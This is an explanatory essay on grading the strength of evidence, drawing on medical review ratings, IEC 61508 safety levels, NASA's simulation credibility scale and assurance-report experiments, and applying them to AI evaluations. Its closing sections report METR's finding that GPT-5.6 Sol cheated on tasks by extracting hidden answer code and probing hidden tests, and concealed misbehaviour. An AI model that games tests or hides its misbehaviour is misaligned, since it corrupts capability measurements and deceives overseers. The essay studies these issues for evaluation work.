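A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and AMSTAR 2 is a tool for rating such reviews. It has 16 items. As the reviewers note in *Investigation of Intervention Solutions to Enhance Adherence to Oral Anticancer Medicines*, seven of the items are critical, and the tool doesn't add the items up into a score. *Poststroke eHealth Technologies–Based Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Recovery* gives the rule:

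| Weaknesses in the review | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| At most one, and it is not critical | High |
| More than one, none of them critical | Moderate |
| One critical flaw | Low |
| More than one critical flaw | Critically low |

A review with more failures can therefore get a better rating. In *Quality assessment and umbrella review of systematic reviews about dance*, which covers dance for people with Parkinson's disease, one review failed four items and was rated moderate because none was critical. Another failed only two but was rated low because it did not show that its authors had fixed their methods in advance. This seems reasonable, since authors without a fixed plan can choose which studies to include after seeing the results.

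However, most reviews are rated at the bottom of the scale. The table combines the dance study with three others: *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, *Addressing meniscal deficiency part 1* (on knee cartilage transplants), and *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy* (on treating children's teeth). The last column gives the chance that two reviews picked at random from the same row have different ratings. If reviews were spread evenly over the four ratings, this chance would be about 75%.

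| Subject | Reviews | Critically low | Low | Moderate | High | Pairs with different ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital health | 93 | 79 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 27% |
| Dance | 55 | 38 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 49% |
| Knee cartilage | 41 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 61% |
| Children's teeth | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 69% |

Of the 200 reviews, 144 were rated critically low. These four studies are not a random sample, and reviews on other subjects have received better ratings. *Role of probiotic supplementation in preventing ventilator-associated pneumonia among critically ill patients* rated at least seven reviews high.

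The ratings could be low because the reviews are poor or because the rule is too strict. The digital health reviewers tested one version of the second explanation by recalculating the ratings with two items no longer treated as critical. Most of the reviews had failed these items, which covered the search for studies and the list of excluded studies. Only 5 of the 79 critically low reviews moved up. The remaining 74 must each have had at least two other critical flaws, so the search and exclusion items were not the main cause of the low ratings.

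The rule can still be harsh on a fairly good review. In the knee cartilage study, one review failed only one of 16 items, the list of excluded studies, and was rated low. Another review failed that item and two others and got the same rating. Someone choosing between them would need the item-by-item results, which the study also provides.

None of these four studies tested whether reviews rated critically low reach wrong conclusions more often than other reviews. Without such a test, it is unclear whether so many reviews deserve the lowest rating.

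Bunching of ratings also inflates raw agreement. Two assessors who assigned ratings at random, in the proportions found for digital health, would agree 73% of the time.

### Chains of safety equipment

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts off a gas supply when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Designers must show by calculation that the system is reliable enough and also respect limits on how simple the hardware may be. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that these limits stop designers from using overly optimistic failure figures to justify a design that is too simple.

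Lundteigen gives two rules for combining parts. When every part has to work, the system can achieve only the lowest safety integrity level (SIL) among them. When either of two parts is enough, the pair can achieve one level above the better part, under certain conditions.

Suppose the gas system has a sensor that can achieve SIL 2, a controller that can achieve SIL 3, and a valve that can achieve only SIL 1:

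| Design | Sensor | Controller | Valves | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two valves | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three valves | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The valves are in series along the pipe, but closing any one of them stops the gas, so the extra valves are backups. Adding a third valve raises the valves' level but not the system's, which now depends on the sensor.

The lowest SIL among a system's parts is only an upper limit on the SIL of the whole system. For a system that acts only occasionally, SIL 2 means failing on fewer than 1% of the occasions when it has to act. If the sensor, the controller and the valves each fail independently on 0.5% of those occasions, the system fails on about 1.5% of them and reaches only SIL 1. Designers have to do this calculation as well, so they don't mistake the upper limit for an estimate.

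The standard also limits the credit for backups. *Rationale*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, describes a related rule that lets combined parts add one level of protection against design errors, but only up to SIL 3.

Some evidence suggests that these limits change what designers do. In the trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), an article on valves explains that the number needed for SIL 3 can depend on the "safe failure fraction", the share of a valve's failures that are harmless or that built-in checks detect. The designer needs three valves if the fraction is below 60%, but only two if it is 60% or higher. Designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove that their valves reach 60%, to save the cost of the third. They can do this by making a better valve or by making more favourable assumptions about the same one. The temptation to choose favourable assumptions is greatest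 just below the threshold, because a valve at 59% is hardly worse than one at 60%.

### NASA drops the minimum

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA wrote a standard for the simulations it uses in critical decisions. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the credibility scale in the July 2008 version. Engineers scored a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, and the overall score was the lowest of the eight. Earlier drafts used a weighted average, but NASA switched to the minimum during the final review by its Engineering Management Board.

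Babula and colleagues apply the scale to a model of vibrations in the James Webb Space Telescope, assuming that all the planned tests and reviews would go well:

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Verification: does the software do what its designers intended? | 1.3 |
| Validation: do its results match measurements? | 3.0 |
| Quality of the input data | 3.0 |
| Analysis of uncertainty | 2.3 |
| Analysis of sensitivity to the inputs | 2.3 |
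| Record of earlier use | 4.0 |
| Management | 3.0 |
| Qualifications of the staff | 4.0 |

The scores average 2.9, but the overall score is 1.3. The model used NASTRAN, a commercial program, and the team had not asked the vendor for its detailed test records, which the vendor might have refused to provide. The program scored 4 for its record of earlier use, partly because it had accurately predicted the behaviour of many spacecraft. Babula and colleagues called this a "catch 22" and wanted later versions of the standard to fix it.

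The verification score also depended on who had reviewed the work. The evidence scored 1 and had a weight of 0.7, while the review scored 2 and had a weight of 0.3. According to Babula and colleagues, the review would have scored 4 if the review team had belonged to a different NASA centre. That would have raised the verification score from 1.3 to 1.9 with no change to the simulation.

In a 2013 handbook, NASA kept the overall score but interpreted the verification levels more generously. Engineers could now assume that widely used commercial software met the two lowest levels. Another Webb model built with NASTRAN got a 4 for verification. Its engineers had carefully measured the numerical errors, but without the new assumption, the missing vendor records would have lowered the score.

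Under the 2016 revision of the standard, engineers assess and report each factor separately. NASA states that the levels are only ordinal, so they shouldn't be used in arithmetic, and that they are not meant for comparing factors. Engineers therefore can't average the levels or use the lowest one as an overall score, since finding the lowest requires comparing factors. NASA makes an exception for the ends of the scale, because 0 always means insufficient evidence and 4 always means the best possible assessment.

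NASA (2024) separated five factors about how engineers developed a simulation from six about how they used it, and stated that combining factors "should be avoided".

The 2016 standard recommends that each project set a threshold for every factor and report any shortfall, instead of giving an overall score. A project that required at least 2 on every factor would see that the vibration model fell short only on verification. Highly qualified staff still couldn't make up for unverified software, but nobody would have to decide whether a 2 for verification was worse than a 3 for management.

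NASA's experience is weaker evidence against the minimum than it may seem. NASA dropped the minimum because of what the scores mean, not because it had led to bad decisions. No NASA project had yet used the scale when Babula and colleagues wrote their paper, and their vibration example was an illustration.

### Using these rules for AI

AI assessors can adopt separate thresholds without further evidence, because the argument for them depends only on what the grades mean. A customer who would let the file-sending agent read email from strangers could require at least Moderate for attack testing, while one who would let it read only internal files might accept Weak. Since nobody has tested the agent against attacks, both should turn it down for now, but the second customer could accept it after a modest amount of testing.

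AI assessors often face a problem similar to the one with NASTRAN. An assessor who can reach a model only through an API is in much the same position as a NASA engineer using a vendor's private code. NASA's solution, which was to assume that widely used code is sound, is less suited to AI models. NASTRAN had earned its reputation through predictions that engineers could check against real spacecraft, while an AI model released three months ago may have millions of users but hardly any record of that kind.

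The extra level for backup equipment is only an analogy for AI monitors. Two valves seldom stick on the same day unless they share a cause, such as dirt in the pipe, but two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same attacks. A table written for valves can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The medical figures on agreement don't predict how often AI assessors will agree, either. Neither the Carnegie Mellon researchers nor Singh and colleagues measured agreement between teams, but this would be fairly easy to do. Two teams that have never worked together could grade the same 30 assessments and publish the kappa for each dimension and for the ceiling, along with the number of assessments at each grade. If both teams graded 27 of the 30 as Absent, they would agree on at least 24, even if they gave higher grades to entirely different assessments.

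## What a graded conclusion tells its reader

Even when assessors agree on a grade, it is useful only if readers take it to mean roughly what the assessors meant. Accounting researchers have tested this for auditors' reports and found that many readers see little difference between limited and reasonable assurance unless the report explains the difference.

### Experiments with auditors' reports

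In 1997, the committee that later became the IAASB proposed letting practitioners give any level of assurance from low to absolute. Readers would infer the level from the type of engagement and the description of the work.

Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000), in *Understanding assurance services reports*, tested how much assurance shareholders took from different reports. Each shareholder read one report, which covered either past events or a forecast and described either more or less work. The shareholders took more assurance from reports about past events, but the amount of work described made no difference. This is awkward for limited assurance, because readers are supposed to learn how much work the practitioner did from the summary of procedures.

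Changing the form of the conclusion seems to help somewhat. Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, compared a high-assurance report with four versions of a moderate one, using 792 shareholders. The versions were:

- an opinion on the procedures
- a statement that nothing had come to the practitioner's attention
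- a positive opinion
- a positive opinion with a paragraph on its limitations

The shareholders generally took less assurance from the moderate reports than from the high one. But adding the paragraph on limitations to a positive opinion made no significant difference, so AI assessors who rely on a page of caveats may not reduce the assurance their readers take.

Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested a more direct remedy. A contrasting statement tells the reader how the evidence and assurance in one kind of engagement compare with those in the other. At the time, only limited assurance reports had to include one. Low and Boo varied the level of assurance and the presence of the statement, and measured how much each participant already knew about assurance. The table shows whether readers took more assurance from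 the reasonable report than from the limited one:

| Reports with a contrasting statement | Less informed readers | More informed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Limited only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The less informed readers needed the statement in both reports. A reader who sees only a reasonable assurance report may not know that a lower level exists, and without that comparison "reasonable" doesn't sound high, because in everyday English it doesn't mean especially good.

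*User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) used reports like those in the middle row of the table. Its participants were Americans, recruited online, who had some experience of buying shares. They read about the greenhouse gas emissions of an invented drinks company, then an accountant's report giving reasonable assurance, limited assurance or a mixture of the two. The groups' ratings of how much verification the report provided, on a scale from 0 to 6, did not differ significantly.

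Sheldon started with 734 participants and kept only 259, excluding people who, for example, didn't know who had written the accountant's report or what it was about. Those who remained were fairly attentive readers, so ordinary readers would presumably do no better.

Sheldon also showed 94 people the company's emissions without any accountant's report. Of these, 82 thought somebody had verified the figures to some extent, and 69 thought the verification was at least medium. Sheldon may have encouraged these answers by asking to what extent the emissions "were verified". Even so, a developer who publishes test results with no grade can't assume readers will treat them as unchecked.

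In another experiment, reported in *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) found that non-professional investors thought a limited assurance report gave more assurance than a reasonable one, the reverse of the intended order. The investors also judged the company a better investment with limited assurance, but only when the sustainability assurance had its own report instead of sharing one with the financial audit.

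Other readers know that limited assurance is weaker than reasonable assurance but underestimate the difference. In *Managing Expectations* (2025), an experiment with MBA students and experienced auditors, the students had less confidence in information with limited assurance than in information with reasonable assurance, but they lowered their confidence less than the auditors did. The auditors know better than the students what the lighter work leaves out, though they can also be wrong.

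None of these experiments used a report about an AI system, and a company buying an AI agent may read more carefully than a small investor. Still, Low and Boo's remedy would be easy to copy. Every report, including those with the highest grade, could print the whole scale and a sentence on what the neighbouring grades would have required. For the claim about the file-sending agent in its test environment, the sentence could be "The grade is Moderate, the second highest of four; Strong would have required more runs and a check that the automatic scorer misses very few leaks."

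### Whether AI reports contain enough to grade

A reader who understands the grades may still be unable to check one, because the report leaves out the facts behind it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report on nine items, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. Counting the individual scores gives:

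| Item | Reports scoring 0 | Reports scoring 1 | Reports scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Assumptions | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Limitations | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Who the evaluators were | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| What they evaluated | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| How they did it | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Access and resources | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 17 | 3 | 0 |
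| Review and communication | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The overall average was 0.86, but the average was only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the choice and payment of evaluators. All 20 reports included at least some account of what the evaluators did, but 13 included nothing about what the developer had allowed the evaluators to see or what resources they had.

If a report's lowest score determined its overall score, 18 of the 20 would get 0. The other two, both papers on Google's Gemini models, would get 1. That would be too harsh as a general verdict, since not every claim depends on all nine items. But a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability does depend on access, because an evaluator with very little access may have missed the ability. *AI Sandboxes* counts missing information as Absent, so under its rule none of those 13 reports could support such a claim on its own.

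Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, so a report that admitted nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for that item. A report with a low score could still be based on excellent tests, but its readers couldn't tell.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a vocabulary for the missing information about access. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, and then define three access levels:

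| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial | A model that is significantly more capable than the last |
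| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internal workings and retrain the model for testing | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code doesn't explain what those standards mean in practice. Time varies as widely as the other two aspects. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before a release, but the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

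More access can correct errors in both directions, but it matters most for a clean result, because someone with deeper access might find an ability that black-box tests missed. The assessor of the file-sending agent was at AL1 at best, which matters much more for 300 clean runs than for a verified leak.

An access level shows what an evaluator was allowed to do, but an evaluator with AL3 access could still spend the time on black-box tests. The labels are also easy to confuse with Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which continue past AAL-3, while AL3 is the highest access level.

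### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its main measures is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

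METR had three ways to treat the runs in which it detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

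For a safety assessment, the standard method may be the least cautious of the three, even though it gives the model no credit for cheating. A model that cheats to get an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting the cheating as a failure can make the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

Suppose somebody wants to claim that "GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours". METR doesn't grade its evidence by dimension. The following grades are an illustration, not METR's judgement, and apply the definitions from *AI Sandboxes*:

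| Dimension | How the claim could fail | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | METR missed some cheating, or the model could have solved honestly some of the tasks on which it cheated | Weak: the estimate changes more than twentyfold with the treatment of cheating |
| Precision | The tasks don't pin the figure down | Weak: even under the standard method, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours |
| Test set-up | Other prompts would have produced a different result | Moderate: METR names its set-up but believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats |
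| Access | Safeguards hid some of the model's abilities | Moderate: METR had the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, but only through an API |
| Freedom to report | OpenAI altered the conclusion | Moderate: OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result |

The ceiling is Weak, and METR would need better evidence on both scoring and precision to raise it. Running the same tasks more often might narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to count a stolen answer.

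METR does keep a narrower conclusion. It believes that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software and research tasks are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore doesn't expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, or to meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This conclusion relies on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That argument is separate from the time horizon, so the time horizon's Weak grade does not limit the conclusion.

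The narrower conclusion still deserves no more than Moderate, because OpenAI supplied the scores and because a trend helps least in the case that matters most, when a model suddenly departs from it. The remaining claim, with its date and scope, is: "On the evidence available to METR in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly more capable at software and research tasks than the best existing models."

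About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model does not reach even the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is below Critical. METR's conclusion is compatible with this claim but doesn't confirm it, because a model could fall short of Critical and still reach High. A reader who saw only that an outside evaluator had "agreed" with OpenAI would miss the difference.

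METR concentrated on what the model can do, so its post is weaker evidence about whether the model tries to do what its developers want. METR did notice that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look better, had monitored its use inside the company, and had told METR about incidents. METR found it partly reassuring that these practices revealed the bad behaviour, because it thinks they would probably reveal worse tendencies too.

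Clumsy misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch, so catching a lot of it doesn't show that evaluators would catch careful misbehaviour. METR accepts a version of this objection. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. According to METR, the usual tests before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

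METR is also unusually clear about OpenAI's control over what it could publish. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An auditor would also want this in the report, because a client who can block unfavourable reports affects which ones the public sees.

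### Inferences that a grade does not support

Readers may want to turn a grade into a probability that the system is safe, but they should not borrow accountants' confidence figures to do so. For *The different types of assurance services and levels of assurance provided*, Hasan, Maijoor and colleagues surveyed 56 assurance firms in 11 countries. According to Sheldon, the firms reported an average of 60% confidence in moderate-assurance engagements and 88% in high-assurance ones. These figures describe how the firms felt about their own work, not about AI models.

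The same evidence can also leave different systems with different probabilities of being acceptable. Suppose a test passes every acceptable agent and 5% of unacceptable ones. One developer has a good record, and only 100 of every 1,000 agents like its own are unacceptable. For another developer, the figure is 600.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable agents that pass | 900 | 400 |
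| Unacceptable agents that pass | 5 | 30 |
| Share of passing agents that are unacceptable | 0.6% | 7% |

An assessor who graded only the test would give both developers the same grade, although an agent from the second is more than ten times as likely to be unacceptable. To get a probability, the reader has to supply the starting figures, and for a new kind of AI system there may be no good source for them.

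Grades can't be used to rank systems assessed under different schemes, because words such as "limited" have no fixed meaning across schemes. Even if the schemes matched, the grades would rank the strength of the evidence rather than the systems. For example, a system with Strong evidence that it leaks in 0.9% of tasks is probably worse than one with Moderate evidence that it leaks in 0.1%.

Rankings can fail even when one organisation tests all the systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a newsletter article, uses the 11.3-hour figure to place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The article also reports the other ways of scoring cheating and METR's warning. Anyone who copied only the comparison into a table would be ranking the models partly by a decision about how to score cheating.

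A grade applies only to the version of the system that was assessed. If an update gives the file-sending agent an email account, the agent could leak files in a way the assessor never tested. A customer also cannot assume that a newer model behaves at least as well as an older one. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Staufer and colleagues recommend that reports state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial retraining, a change to a component or a new use. A customer could then tell whether an update calls for another assessment.

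Whether to deploy a system depends on how much harm a failure would do and what the alternatives are, so a high grade doesn't settle the decision. Suppose an assessor has Strong evidence that an agent sends files out without permission in fewer than 1% of tasks. A leak would do little harm to a printing firm that gives the agent 20 tasks a month, all involving public brochures, so the firm might sensibly use the agent even if the evidence were only Moderate. A law firm that gives it 5,000 tasks a month, all involving confidential files, could have nearly 50 leaks a month even if the claim is true, so it should refuse the agent despite the Strong grade.

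A low grade is at most weak evidence that a system is dangerous. It usually means that nobody did the relevant test or that the report doesn't describe it, and both are common for acceptable and unacceptable systems. If 65% of reports on acceptable systems don't say what access the evaluator had, compared with 75% of reports on unacceptable ones, the omission multiplies the odds that a system is unacceptable by only about 1.15 (0.75 ÷ 0.65).

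A developer's silence about the access it gave would be more suspicious if nearly every developer with an acceptable model disclosed this. A refusal can already be informative if the assessor asked for something that other developers routinely provide and the developer had no good reason to withhold it. A report that grades a dimension Absent should therefore state whether the assessor ran out of time, never asked for the evidence, or asked and was refused.
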